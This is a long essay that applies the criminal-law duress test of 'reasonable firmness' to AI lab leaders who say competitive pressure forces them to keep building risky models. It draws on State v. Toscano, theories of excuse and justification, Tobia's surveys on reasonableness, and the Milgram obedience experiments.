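# The "person of reasonable firmness" standard applied to the leaders of AI labs

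## The duress test and the origin of "reasonable firmness"

The leaders of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems often say that they cannot stop alone. They argue that if one company paused, its rivals would carry on, and the pause would only hand them the lead. American criminal law has a test for such claims of pressure. The defence of duress excuses some people who did wrong under threat, if "a person of reasonable firmness" in their situation would have been unable to resist. No court has tried an AI executive under this test, but it can also be used to make a moral judgment. The question is then whether a reasonably firm person would have given way to the competition, granted that it is real.

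OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known of these companies, which people in the field call labs. They build large general-purpose models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text, code and images and can then write, answer questions, produce software and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The labs' leaders think such systems could do enormous harm. In May 2023 the heads of all three (Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis) signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, which ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The dangers lab leaders describe range from people using models to make biological weapons to systems escaping human control altogether. Someone who believes this and keeps building owes an explanation, and a common one is competition. Executives,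 senior researchers and directors may all give this explanation, but they face different pressures.

### The wording of section 2.09

The phrase "reasonable firmness" comes from the *Model Penal Code*, a template for state criminal law. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, adopted the Code in 1962. It is not binding on courts by itself, but many states drew on it when they rewrote their criminal law, and judges still cite it.

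Section 2.09(1) gives a defence to someone who was coerced into committing an offence by "unlawful force", used or threatened, against himself or anyone else. The force or threat must be one that "a person of reasonable firmness in his situation would have been unable to resist". Under section 2.09(2), a person loses the defence if he recklessly put himself in a situation where duress was probable.

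Coercion means that the threat was the reason for the act, so someone who would have joined a robbery anyway cannot claim duress because they were threatened with a gun. Carolina Academic Press' *Understanding Criminal Law* (2022) explains that the older judge-made rule covered only people who committed the crime demanded of them, while the Code also covers someone whom unlawful force drives to commit a different one.

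"Unlawful force" is the narrowest part of the test. New Jersey Courts' *Duress* (1982), the standard instruction that judges in that state read to juries, defines it as force, including confinement, used on a person without their consent. The Code's definition adds that the force must be a crime or a civil wrong. In *Excuse*, the legal scholar Leo Katz gives the example of a bank robber who needed the money to keep up with his mortgage. He may have been desperate, and he would have lost his house, but foreclosure is legal, so he has no defence of duress.

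The words "in his situation" let a jury consider physical facts such as age, size and health, but not a timid temperament. The test is therefore partly objective, and a defendant must prove more than that he was terrified.

"Unable to resist" cannot be taken quite literally, because a man who signs a false document after someone threatens his wife still controls his hand. Hawaii State Legislature's *Duress*, which prints that state's version of the section with a commentary, accepts that coerced conduct is voluntary in the legal sense, since it follows from a conscious decision. Some judges have described the will as "overborne" by threats. Katz objects that a person facing a terrible choice still has a working will and lacks only good options, and *Utilitarian Theory of Duress* (1999) also argues that nobody can distinguish coerced acts from other acts by how free they are. If that is right,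 "unable" expresses a judgment about fairness. The defendant was physically able to resist, and the jury has to decide whether anyone could fairly have expected him to.

### State v. Toscano

A New Jersey case about a chiropractor, *State v. Toscano*, shows how the parts of the test work together. Justice Pashman (1977) set out the facts in the state supreme court's opinion. William Leonardo ran a ring that staged accidents in shops and theatres and claimed on the owners' insurance. Two doctors regularly supplied the false medical reports. In January 1970 the ring staged two falls, two days apart, with the same "victim", and one of the doctors confused the two falls when he spoke to an insurer's claims adjuster. The adjuster became suspicious, so Leonardo needed another doctor to vouch for the second fall.

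He turned to Joseph Toscano, who knew Leonardo's brother as a patient and friend and had heard from him that William used drugs and had a gang. Leonardo telephoned three times. On the first call he asked for a favour, and Toscano pretended to have a patient with him and ended the call. A few days later, on a Thursday evening, Leonardo asked for the report and told Toscano he was "going to do it". Toscano refused and again made an excuse to hang up. On Friday evening Leonardo was shouting. He reminded Toscano that his new place had a very dark entrance and that he left it with his wife, and said the two of them would "jump at shadows" on the way out.

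Toscano thought about calling the police but did not, hoping the trouble would go away. Over the weekend he filled in the form, and on Sunday morning he handed it to the supposed patient along with a bill. By his own account, he received nothing for it. Afterwards he moved, got an unlisted telephone number and applied unsuccessfully for a gun permit.

The prosecution said that Toscano had written the report because he owed the brother money from gambling. The trial judge did not let the jury decide whether Toscano had acted under duress. He told the jurors that the law excused only a person facing "present, imminent and impending" danger, such as someone at the point of a gun, and that anyone with time to go to the police had a duty not to give in, whatever he feared. The jury convicted Toscano, and the court fined him $500. An appeal court upheld the conviction, stressing that he had had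 ample opportunity to report the threat.

All seven members of the supreme court voted to reverse and send the case back for a new trial. Pashman did not accept that only a "gun at the head" could excuse. The police cannot always stop a criminal from carrying out a threat later, he reasoned, and a threat to a wife or child may weigh more than a threat to oneself. He also took up a remark by the Code's drafters that "long and wasting pressure" can break a person down more effectively than the prospect of instant destruction. From then on duress was a defence in New Jersey to any crime except murder, in the Code's own words, and judges were no longer to screen out cases where the danger was not imminent. Juries would instead weigh:

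- how immediate the threatened harm was;
- how grave it was;
- how serious the crime was;
- who was in danger;
- what chances the defendant had to escape or resist;
- what chances he had to seek help from the authorities.

The court left open whether Toscano deserved an acquittal. The prosecutor and the state's Attorney General had argued that even a looser test should not excuse him, and a jury might have agreed. He had a telephone and about a day and a half to seek help between the last call and the delivery. In his favor, the crime was minor and the threat extended to his wife. The 1982 jury instruction from the New Jersey Courts keeps all of these factors but counts the chance to seek official help only "if realistic", which would have helped him.

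The legislature enacted the same test, which remains in New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Duress* (2023). Other states defined the defense more narrowly. The New York State Senate's *Duress*, for example, requires the force to be "physical" and any threat of it to be "imminent".

### Between cowardice and heroism

Older courts had already applied a standard of firmness by asking whether the threat would have moved a man of "ordinary fortitude and courage". The Code's drafters had to decide how high to set the standard, and they had two rival views to consider.

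Sir James Fitzjames Stephen, the Victorian judge and historian of criminal law, distrusted the whole defence. He wrote in 1883 that the law should forbid a crime most clearly when the temptation to commit it is strongest. On this view a threat is one more temptation, and excusing people who give in to it weakens the law when they most need a reason to obey. An Alabama court doubted that the threat of punishment achieves much here, observing that some people do accept death rather than kill an innocent person, but not because they fear prison. Some later commentators went to the other extreme and wanted the jury to ask only whether the defendant, with his own strengths and weaknesses, had lost the capacity to act as he wished. Under that rule a jury could acquit a nervous man of an act for which it would convict a bolder one.

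The drafters took a middle course, which Pashman quotes at length. They wanted a standard that "normal members of the community" could meet. They wrote that it is "hypocritical" to condemn someone for failing a test if his judges are not prepared to affirm that they "should and could" pass it when their own turn came, meaning that standing firm was right and that they would have been capable of it. Borrowing a phrase from the law professor Henry Hart, the drafters said it would be "personally and socially debilitating" to accept cowardice as a defence, and just as debilitating to make heroism the legal minimum.

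It is less clear how this reasoning applies to very large harms. In *Abbott v. The Queen*, a case about a commune member who killed on his leader's orders, a British court imagined a terrorist who threatens a man's family and makes him plant a bomb in an aircraft or a crowded market. Katz quotes the judges' worry that such a man would go free, having gained useful experience, and that the terrorist could then use him again. They asked whether there was any limit to the number of people someone might kill to save himself and his family. The common law refused the defence for killing altogether, and *Toscano* kept that bar for murder.

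The Code has no such bar. Under it, the seriousness of the act affects how much pressure a reasonably firm person would withstand before doing it. A threat that excuses filing a false insurance form might fall far short of excusing a bombing. This makes it harder to excuse lab leaders, because the harms they themselves describe are among the most serious possible. They can fairly reply that adding to the chance of a disaster is different from killing people they can see. Even so, a small chance of a catastrophe on that scale is much more serious than a chiropractor's false insurance form.

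### Excuse and justification

Duress is an excuse. H2O's *Duress*, a chapter in an open legal casebook, explains that a person who pleads an excuse accepts that the act was wrong but asks for less blame, or none, because of the circumstances. A justification is the claim that the act was right, or at least permissible. The Code treats that claim separately, in section 3.02, as "choice of evils". The section covers people who break the law to prevent a greater harm, such as a hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard.

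Katz shows that duress is not just a special case of this, even though the victim of a threat is usually avoiding something terrible. Someone who helps to kill several people to save his own life has plainly not chosen the lesser evil, yet we might still forgive him for yielding. Even when the coerced person did choose the lesser evil, Katz thinks we sympathize with him because the pressure was intolerable.

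The labs' plea comes in both forms, and speakers can switch between them without noticing. "If we stop, someone more reckless will get there first, so the world is safer with us in front" is a justification, meaning that building is the right thing to do. A leader who says "Nobody in my position could have held out against the investors and the competition" is offering an excuse and conceding that building was wrong. A lawyer may plead both in the alternative, but they need different evidence. The justification depends on whether the world is safer with a careful lab in front, and the leader's courage has no bearing on that, so the firmness test applies only to the excuse.

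### Where the law stops and the moral test begins

The duress plea would fail in court. Training a powerful model is not in itself a crime, so ordinarily there would be nothing to excuse. If there were, the defendant would still have to show unlawful force. Market pressure does not qualify, because a rival that raises more money or releases a better model commits no offence and threatens no one with physical harm. Courts have also rejected the plea from defendants who feared for their jobs or finances.

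Suppose pressure of this kind could still count as a moral excuse. That means dropping some of the law's limits, and the easiest to drop is the rule that the threat must come from an unlawful human act. Katz compares two drivers on a narrow mountain road, each of whom runs over a drunk man lying in the way. One has an escaped prisoner beside him who will shoot if he stops. The other has no brakes and could save the man only by swerving over the edge. The first driver might well have the defence and the second almost certainly would not, although both had to choose between their own life and a stranger's. The drafters explained that when a person made the threat, the state can prosecute that person instead, but when the brakes failed, nobody would answer for the death. Critics reply that all that matters is whether the driver deserves punishment. Someone making a moral judgment has no prosecutions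 to bring, so they can side with the critics.

However, the drafters' worry returns in a different form, because labs in a race put pressure on each other. If every leader may use pressure from rival labs as an excuse, nobody is answerable for the race.

The restriction to bodily harm is much harder to set aside. According to Carolina Academic Press, the Code's official commentary leaves out threats to property and reputation because they "cannot exercise sufficient power over persons of 'reasonable firmness'". This is a judgment about firmness, whereas the rule about unlawful human threats concerned whom to prosecute. Anyone who borrows the standard also borrows that judgment, unless they can show that an AI lab's position is special. The judgment is open to challenge because the commentary gives little argument for it. Pashman allowed, in a footnote, that the destruction of someone's property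 or good name could sometimes be a greater evil than a crime, but he thought such cases belonged under justification.

Much of the duress test also applies to lab leaders. The leader admits the wrong. The comparison is with a reasonably firm person in the same post, so being unusually timid is no excuse. The size of the harm must still be weighed against the strength of the pressure. The jury's questions about escape and official help apply almost unchanged: could the leader have resigned, declined to train the next model, or asked a government to step in? One difference is that a jury must convict or acquit, while moral blame comes in degrees, so a leader might have a partial excuse.

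New Jersey's judges also disagreed about who should have to prove duress. Pashman put the burden on the defendant because he thought such an open-ended test invited abuse. Judge Conford, who agreed with the rest of the result, dissented on this point. He thought duress was no more open to abuse than self-defence, and that it was enough to require the defendant to produce some evidence first. By 1982 the New Jersey Courts were telling juries that the State had to disprove duress beyond a reasonable doubt. The same question arises when people judge lab leaders outside court. A moral judgment doesn't send anyone to prison, so there is less reason to give lab leaders the benefit of every doubt, and they know far more than outsiders do about the pressure they were under. It seems fair to ask them for the details. But the drafters' point about hypocrisy applies to lab leaders' critics as well.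 Someone who condemns a lab leader for carrying on has to be prepared to say that they themselves should and could have stopped, in that job and with those rivals.

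## Whether reasonable firmness means average conduct or good conduct

The Code's drafters wanted a standard that "normal members of the community" could meet, but they left some doubt about whether a normal or reasonable person behaves as most people do or as people should. Average conduct and good conduct can differ greatly under heavy pressure.

Suppose a chief executive believes that his lab's next model could help someone kill a great many people, or could escape human control. He would rather not train it, but a rival lab is about to train a similar one, so he goes ahead to keep his company from falling behind. Nobody has threatened to hurt him. Most people in his job might well have done the same, and how the standard applies to him depends largely on whether that counts in his favour.

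### Three readings of "reasonable"

The legal scholar Kevin Tobia (2018), in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, sorts theories of reasonableness into three groups. On a statistical theory, reasonable conduct is what is common or average. Some scholars trace this view to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in 1881 that the general welfare requires "a certain average of conduct". Tobia thinks they misread him, since Holmes's model was the "ideal average prudent man". On a prescriptive theory, reasonable conduct is good conduct. Some supporters judge this by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent, while others look to the values of the community or to what a virtuous person would do. Tobia defends the third kind of theory, a mixture in which what people do and what they ought to do both help determine what is reasonable.

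Few legal theorists now defend the purely statistical reading. Peter Westen, a criminal law scholar whom Tobia quotes, objects that average people sometimes behave much worse than they should and are still responsible for it. Careless conduct can be common, and most people in a society can share an unreasonable belief, such as a racist one. The United Kingdom's Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 2014. British judges have long pictured the reasonable man as a passenger on "the Clapham omnibus", a London bus, and Lord Reed explained that calling real passengers as witnesses could not prove what this man would do. By the same reasoning, a lab leader could not prove what a reasonably firm person would do by calling other lab leaders to testify that they would have gone ahead too.

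The purely prescriptive reading does not fit well with excuses. In many places, someone who kills after provocation that would have moved a reasonable person is guilty of manslaughter rather than murder. But an ideally good person would not kill under any provocation, so if "reasonable" meant ideal, the rule would never apply. Duress raises the same difficulty, because a perfectly courageous person would refuse to do wrong under any threat, and nobody held to that standard would have a defence. The good-conduct standard must therefore be that of someone decent and fairly brave, and it is hard to say how brave without knowing something about how people actually behave.

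Tobia uses duress as one example of the mixture. He argues that if people turned out to be generally weak-willed, neither their weakness nor the firmness of an ideal person would set the standard of reasonable firmness. He does not say how much weight the average and the ideal should each have. A judge could start from the ideal and lower it where experience shows that it is too hard to reach, or start from the average and raise it where common practice is plainly bad. A judge could also treat both as evidence in every case. The starting point might change the result for the chief executive. If the judge starts from the ideal, the chief executive should have refused, and he has to show why that was too much to expect. A judge who starts from the average would excuse him for acting as his rivals did, unless somebody showed that their behaviour fell badly short.

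### How people judge what is reasonable

Tobia tested whether ordinary people use the word in this mixed way, recruiting them through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In his first experiment, 48 people gave the figure they thought reasonable for each of 20 quantities, such as hours of television watched in a day or lies told in a week. Tobia compared their answers with other people's estimates of the average and ideal figures, taken from an earlier study. The mean "reasonable" answer fell between the average and the ideal for 17 of the 20 quantities, compared with about a third expected by chance. For television, the average was four hours, the ideal two and the reasonable figure three. In a second experiment, 59 people answered the same questions while imagining that they were on a jury, and 18 of the 20 answers fell in between.

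Many of these quantities have little to do with law, so Tobia ran a third experiment with 217 people and thirteen questions closer to what courts decide. Separate groups estimated the average, the ideal, the reasonable and the "legally reasonable" figure. People put the average wait before a criminal trial at seventeen weeks, the ideal at seven and the legally reasonable wait at ten. The reasonable figure fell between the average and the ideal on eleven of the thirteen questions, as did the legally reasonable figure.

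The third experiment also gave some sign that ideals count for more than averages on legal questions. Tobia fitted a statistical model that predicted the "reasonable" answers from the average and ideal answers. In the first two experiments, the average and the ideal carried roughly equal weight. In the third, the ideal had a weight of 0.65 for the legally reasonable answers and the average only 0.36. For the plain "reasonable" answers, the average's contribution fell short of the strict threshold Tobia had set. Thirteen questions are too few to support a firm conclusion, but if the pattern holds, it would weaken the case of a defendant whose main argument is that everyone does the same thing.

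Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025), in *The Nature of Reasonableness*, repeated the exercise with 2,351 people in ten countries, comparing the median answers to 33 questions. In nine of the countries, the legally reasonable figure lay between the average and the ideal, or equalled one of them, on at least 85 per cent of the questions. India was the exception at 30 per cent, about what chance would produce, though the Indian answers were odd in other ways, such as putting the ideal share of bullied schoolchildren above the average share. Among 53 Polish legal experts, the figure also reached 85 per cent. The pattern is weaker if ties do not count as falling in between, with Lithuania dropping from 100 per cent to just under half.

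An experiment by Christopher Jaeger, which Tobia and colleagues describe, comes closer to the chief executive's plea. Jaeger gave 99 Americans accounts of accidents and asked whether the defendant had been negligent. He told some of them that 90 per cent of people in the defendant's position would have taken the precaution the defendant omitted, and others that only 10 per cent would have. He also varied whether the precaution was worth its cost. What other people would have done affected the verdicts, but whether the precaution was worth its cost had no effect. His instructions to the mock jurors mentioned "ordinary care", though, which may have led them to favour custom. In a survey of more than 600 law professors, 84 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that what is ordinary or customary should inform judgments of reasonableness. Seventy per cent took the same view of what is good,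 meaning just or fair, and 40 per cent of what is efficient.

People's judgments also depend on the outcome. In another study that Tobia and colleagues report, mock jurors considered a therapist who had assessed how dangerous a patient was. Of those told that the patient later became violent, 24 per cent found the therapist negligent, compared with 6 per cent of those told that there had been no violence and 9 per cent of those told nothing about the outcome. A lab leader can expect people to judge the same decision, made under the same pressure, much more harshly after a disaster than before one.

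None of these experiments asked about courage. Three hours of television is a compromise between two and four, but the chief executive has no such middle option when deciding whether to train the model. An intermediate standard could still set how much pressure he should withstand before giving in. How people use a word also may not be how judges ought to use it. Tobia tries to close this gap by arguing that the mixed sense fits the history of the legal phrase and works across more areas of law than its competitors. In the later essay *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, Tobia (2026) concludes that the evidence counts against reading the ordinary word as a "demanding moral criterion". Critics of the labs can still hold leaders to a very high standard, but they would need to defend it on moral grounds rather than by appeal to the ordinary meaning of "reasonable".

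### When a whole industry would yield

If reasonable firmness means average conduct, and every rival chief executive would also train a dangerous model under the same pressure, then they all have an excuse. Each can cite the others as proof that a normal person would have given in, even though the others' giving in is also the pressure he complains of. The standard also falls as chief executives become more willing to give in.

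A US court faced a version of this problem in *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about a tugboat. The boat lost its cargo in a storm, and the cargo's owners complained that it had carried no reliable radio. The defendant replied that similar boats commonly went without one. Judge Learned Hand rejected that as a complete answer. He accepted that common prudence is reasonable prudence in most cases, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices, and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". On this approach, an industry's habits are evidence of what is reasonable, but a court can still find the whole industry at fault.

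The chief executive could fairly reply that a radio was a modest expense, and a tug owner who bought one would hardly have lost his business to the owners who did not, whereas a lab that refused to train the next model might lose its investors and its best staff. Hand was also dealing with care, not firmness, and the tug owner was under little pressure to go without a radio. But this reply depends on how heavy the pressure is, and the number of others who yield to it doesn't change that. If the pressure is heavy enough, it would excuse a chief executive who was the only one to yield.

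The average reading still leaves open whose average to use. The drafters wrote of normal members of the community, not normal members of a trade. Only a handful of people run leading AI labs, and they are not a random sample, since someone unwilling to build dangerous models would probably have avoided the job or left it. If the comparison is with an ordinary member of the public in the chief executive's job, his rivals' conduct does not show what that person would do. Tobia points out that beliefs about what is typical can differ from the facts. Each lab leader may be sure that all the others would go ahead, and some may be wrong.

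The mixed reading gives a less definite result. If every rival would yield, that is some evidence that refusing is hard, and a judge should take it seriously, but it does not show that refusing is too hard to expect, particularly when the likely harm is so large. On the good-conduct reading, the number of people who yield does not matter in itself, and a judge could blame them all.

### What "unable to resist" means

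People who act under threat choose and plan, some with a good deal of skill. In *Duress: A Philosophical Account of the Defense in Law*, the legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein (1995) mentions a man who swallowed balloons of cocaine and smuggled them from Colombia to the United States after someone threatened to kill him and his family. Toscano, the New Jersey chiropractor, made out a bill to go with his false report. The law professor John Lawrence Hill observes in *A Utilitarian Theory of Duress* that duress is arguably the only excuse open to someone who acted voluntarily, rationally and with full information.

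An English court nonetheless held in 1971 that a jury should acquit if threats had overcome the accused's will to the point that the crime was "no longer the voluntary act of the accused". In the philosopher Antony Duff's milder version, the defence covers people whose fear was strong enough to disturb the reasoning of even a sober and reasonably firm person.

The strong version does not fit the rest of the test. If a threat removed someone's power to choose, the seriousness of the crime would not matter, because he could no more refuse to sign a false insurance form than refuse to take part in a bombing. The test would also have to favour timid people, who lose that power soonest, but the Code's drafters deliberately excluded temperament. Duff's version avoids the second problem by using a firm person's fear as the standard, but it still covers only people too frightened to think clearly.

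The chief executive would probably fail either version of the standard. A large training run takes long preparation. He has to find the money and computer chips, assign staff and approve the plan, and he could change his mind at any stage. Exhaustion and constant worry may well have made his judgment worse, and the drafters recognised that prolonged pressure can break people. But he would have to show that this happened to him, and a rival's launch date is not enough to show it.

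If "unable" is instead a judgment about fairness, it has a weaker sense, as it often does in ordinary speech. A father who says he couldn't come to a meeting because his daughter was in hospital means that nobody could fairly have asked him to come. This reading leaves open why some sacrifices are too much to ask, and theories of duress give different answers.

### The lesser evil and the limits of punishment

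The criminal law scholars Wayne LaFave and Austin Scott argue that it is better for someone facing two evils to choose the smaller one, so the coerced person did the right thing. Finkelstein objects that this theory would allow the defence in far too many cases. A driver threatened with a broken finger would have a defence to a parking offence, since a broken finger is worse than illegal parking, yet courts generally require a threat of death or serious injury. The theory also has trouble with cases where the coerced person is mistaken about the threat. A man who robs a bank because somebody is pointing a gun at him seems no less deserving of the defence if the gun turns out to be empty, even though the robbery prevented no greater evil.

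This theory treats duress as a justification, so firmness is irrelevant to it. A judge applying it to the chief executive would need to know whether his lab takes more care than the rival and whether a second dangerous model adds to the danger. His rivals' willingness to go ahead matters only because it affects the consequences of his choice.

Other writers in the same utilitarian tradition look at the effects of punishment. Thomas Hobbes reasoned that the threat of punishment cannot deter a man who will die now if he refuses to commit a crime and later if he commits it, because committing it gains him time. Jeremy Bentham made a similar point, and Hill builds on it in his theory that duress excuses people whom the law could not have deterred. Finkelstein, following the philosopher Anthony Kenny, replies that if coerced crimes are hard to deter, a legislature that cared only about deterrence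 might instead raise the penalties for them.

The chief executive has a weak case under Hill's theory. He is afraid of losing a commercial race, and a large enough fine or a prison sentence could outweigh that fear. He might welcome a law that threatened him and his rivals with both, because he could then stop without falling behind. There may be no such law where he works, but if one could have deterred him, he was not in the position of Hobbes's man, whom no punishment could deter.

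Peter Westen and James Mangiafico argued in 2003 that duress is a justification and not an excuse. Westen defines reasonableness, in a passage Tobia quotes, as acting in ways that are right, or at least not wrong. This definition suggests one route to that conclusion, because if a person of reasonable firmness would have yielded, then yielding was not wrong and needs no excuse. The law professors Larry Alexander and Kim Ferzan reach a similar view from the idea that people may give special weight to their own interests. A mother does no wrong if she saves her own child before two strangers' children, and perhaps she may also break a law for her child's sake when an impartial observer would not.

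If duress justifies a coerced robber's act, the shopkeeper perhaps ought not to resist him, because people normally have no right to fight off someone who is acting rightly. If duress only excuses the robber, his act is still wrong and the shopkeeper may defend himself. Similarly, if a chief executive were fully justified in putting people at risk with a dangerous model, they would have little ground for complaint, which is hard to accept when they never agreed to the risk. Allowing him to give his own interests special weight does not help his case much either. Most people would let a man put his own life before a stranger's, but few would let him put his company's market position before thousands of strangers' lives.

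### A fair opportunity to do right

Joshua Dressler, a leading American writer on duress, argues that a coerced person still has free will but lacks a fair opportunity to use it lawfully. His account moved the discussion away from the idea that coercion damages the will. In a similar general theory of responsibility, David Brink and Dana Nelkin argue that a person is responsible if he can recognise and act on good reasons and has a fair chance to do so. Toscano could tell that the report was dishonest and could have refused to write it, but he arguably lacked a way to refuse without putting his wife in danger.

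This fits the weaker sense of "unable" very well. Hill complains that it is too vague to help anyone decide a case. He groups Dressler with writers who treat duress as a moral judgment in disguise, and objects that their theories don't explain why coercion excuses or help a judge decide when a situation is coercive. The complaint is serious, because someone who says that Toscano lacked a fair opportunity may only be saying that we should not blame him.

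The theory at least focuses on the consequences of refusing. The chief executive admits the danger, so he can recognise it, and his case depends on what he would have lost by refusing and whether he had a way out that would have harmed him less. Losing a job or a lead in the market is a real loss, but a person can survive it, and that makes his case much weaker than Toscano's. He may lose more by refusing if every rival would go ahead, and to that extent their conduct helps his case, though their mere agreement that he had no choice does not.

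The timing of a leader's chance to refuse also matters. Finkelstein notes that someone who knowingly enters a coercive situation bears some blame for what he does there, and the Code's rule on recklessness works the same way. A founder who raised money by promising to build the most powerful models in the world may have little room to refuse later, but he had plenty when he made the promise.

### Good people who do wrong

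Finkelstein explains differently why we forgive people like Toscano. She thinks the usual theories overlook that a person can accept responsibility for an act and admit that it was bad, yet show that it was understandable and that nobody should punish him for it. On her account, coerced acts come from character traits we endorse, such as loyalty and prudence. Toscano wrote a false report because he was afraid for himself and his wife. We would not want people to be indifferent to such threats, and the concern that led him to do wrong is one we value in a husband.

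She finds support in Aristotle, who distinguished between judging what a person did and judging what the person is like. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he wrote that we pardon someone who does wrong under pressure that "overstrains human nature" and that no one could withstand. But he thought a person should die rather than commit certain acts, and he found it absurd that a character in a play by Euripides claimed to have been compelled to kill his own mother. Aristotle compares the person with human beings in general, so people in an industry could not meet his test by showing that everyone else in it yields too.

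The main weakness of Finkelstein's theory is that almost any motive can be given a respectable name. A greedy man can call himself prudent, and a gangster can say he was loyal to his friends. Good traits can also lead to terrible acts, and we can admire a man's devotion to his family without excusing him for planting a bomb to protect them. The theory needs an account of which traits count and how much harm they can excuse.

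Ambition is the obvious difficulty for the chief executive. In most businesses people approve of the wish to win because it leads to better products and lower prices. But their approval has limits, just as a runner who badly wants to win still may not trip the others. If the chief executive believes that his model could kill many people, the usual reasons for welcoming his competitiveness no longer apply. Loyalty and prudence also protect something a person already has, whereas ambition is a wish for more. The law draws a similar line between threats and offers. Finkelstein notes that a poor man who commits a crime in return for a well-paid job cannot plead duress. A chief executive who trains a model in order to be first looks more like this man than like Toscano.

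The chief executive may have better motives than ambition, such as a wish to protect his employees' jobs or a fear of what a careless rival would do with the lead. Finkelstein's theory would give him more credit for these, but only if they were his actual reasons. A critic can question them, as the prosecutor questioned Toscano's, by asking whether the chief executive would have trained the model for the money or the glory even without a rival.

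In *Distinctive Duress*, the philosopher Craig Agule develops a related idea that may suit the chief executive better, because it does not depend on fear. He argues that nobody can attend to everything, so good people are more alert to some reasons than to others. A good friend, for example, notices sooner than a stranger would that you are unhappy. But this also means that good people overlook other reasons, and sometimes those are the ones that should have decided the matter.

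Agule's main example is Abra, a mother in a peaceful country with few economic opportunities. She wants to emigrate for her children's sake, and after weeks of thought she submits false papers that take her family to the front of the visa queue. Agule thinks she acted wrongly, because the other families in the queue had just as much at stake. He also thinks she has no ordinary excuse, because her mind was working normally and it would be condescending to tell her that she couldn't help acting as a mother. Yet her mistake came from the same concern that made her a good parent, and nobody could reasonably have expected her to give full weight to the strangers' interests. Agule calls this defence "distinctive duress" and places it partway between a justification and an excuse. In Gideon Rosen's less flattering version, we ask people only for basic decency, not perfect commitment to morality,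 and basically decent people will sometimes do wrong.

Agule admits that a good mother might have waited in the queue. If so, it is unclear why Abra's devotion should reduce her blame for pushing in front of other people's children, especially since she had several weeks to think about them.

The chief executive resembles Abra in some ways. He too had time to think, and his job trains him to notice his own company's interests before anyone else's. He might say that years of watching rivals and investors had made him less alert to the safety of strangers. But Agule's reasoning helps him only a little. Agule holds that people do well to specialise because it makes them more alert to the matters that come up often, that they can affect, and that are most important. Whether the next model could cause a catastrophe is about as important as anything in a chief executive's job, and he has more power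 over it than almost anyone. A parent who overlooks strangers in a visa queue may still be a good parent, but a chief executive who gives too little weight to the chance that his own product will kill people is not doing his job well.

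## How firm people are when tested

A judge who sets the standard of firmness partly by what people actually do needs to know how they behave under pressure. So does anyone who wants to affirm, as the Code's drafters required, that they themselves "should and could" have held out. Nobody seems to have tested this in the heads of AI labs, but psychologists have tested it in ordinary volunteers, who gave way much more often than people had predicted.

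### Milgram's obedience experiments

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes an experiment at Yale University with 40 men aged 20 to 50, among them postal clerks, salesmen, engineers and labourers. They thought they were taking part in a study of memory. Each man received $4.50 and was told at the start that he could keep it whatever happened.

The volunteer played a "teacher" who had to give a "learner" in the next room an electric shock for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time on a machine with 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake, and the learner was an accountant whom Milgram had trained for the part. The learner pounded on the wall at 300 volts and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts and then made no more sound. If the teacher wanted to stop, the experimenter used up to four set phrases, ending with "You have no other choice,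 you must go on." If the teacher still refused, the session ended.

All 40 men went as far as 300 volts. Five stopped there, nine stopped a little later, and 26 (65 per cent) went on to 450 volts. Many of the men sweated, trembled and stuttered, and three had uncontrollable fits of nervous laughter.

None of these men could have pleaded duress, because nobody had threatened them. They could have left with their money if they were willing to displease a stern man in a grey coat. If most people give way to so little pressure, a standard based on average conduct would be very low.

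However, the rate varied enormously with the set-up. Milgram ran more than twenty versions. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 of them, in which 43.6 per cent of the 740 volunteers went to the maximum.

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else pressed the switch while the volunteer read out the questions | 37 of 40 |
| Two other "teachers" urged the volunteer to obey | 29 of 40 |
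| The volunteer could hear the learner cry out from the next room | 25 of 40 |
| The learner sat in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| The volunteer held the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| The experimenter left the room | 9 of 40 |
| The learner was a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Two other "teachers" refused to go on | 4 of 40 |
| The volunteer chose the level of shock himself | 1 of 40 |

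The groups were small, so small differences between them mean little. The large differences are hard to dismiss, and they make it doubtful that people have a fixed amount of firmness that an experiment could measure.

Later experiments have mostly found high rates of obedience too. Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, tested 70 adults but stopped each session at 150 volts, when the learner first protested, to spare the volunteers. He chose that point because 79 per cent of Milgram's volunteers who went past it continued to the end. Burger's volunteers obeyed only slightly less often than Milgram's. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* reports that 36 of 40 people pressed every switch up to 150 volts, compared with 31 of 40 in a second group who had first taught the learner. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

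Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2010) got a different result in *Defying Unjust Authority*. They told volunteers to make 15 increasingly hostile comments to someone who kept failing at a task, and only 30 per cent continued to the end.

### Whether the volunteers believed it

Some critics think Milgram's volunteers obeyed because they saw through the deception. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram’s Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2019) analysed an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata, of how far the volunteers believed the shocks were real. In 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, those who fully believed they were causing pain gave lower shocks on average than those who had doubts. PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram’s experiments casts doubts on his claims* describes an earlier analysis of 91 recorded conversations with volunteers after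 their sessions. Most of the obedient volunteers said they had continued because they thought the learner was not really being harmed.

Milgram's volunteers had an obvious motive to say afterwards that they had not believed the shocks were real, and disbelief does not easily explain why so many of them trembled. When Milgram asked them how painful the last shocks had been, their average answer was 13.42 on a scale that ended at 14. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* reports that only 27 of about 800 volunteers in earlier experiments disobeyed, although many were ordered to give another person real shocks. But the people receiving the shocks had presumably agreed to take part, which made obeying easier to defend.

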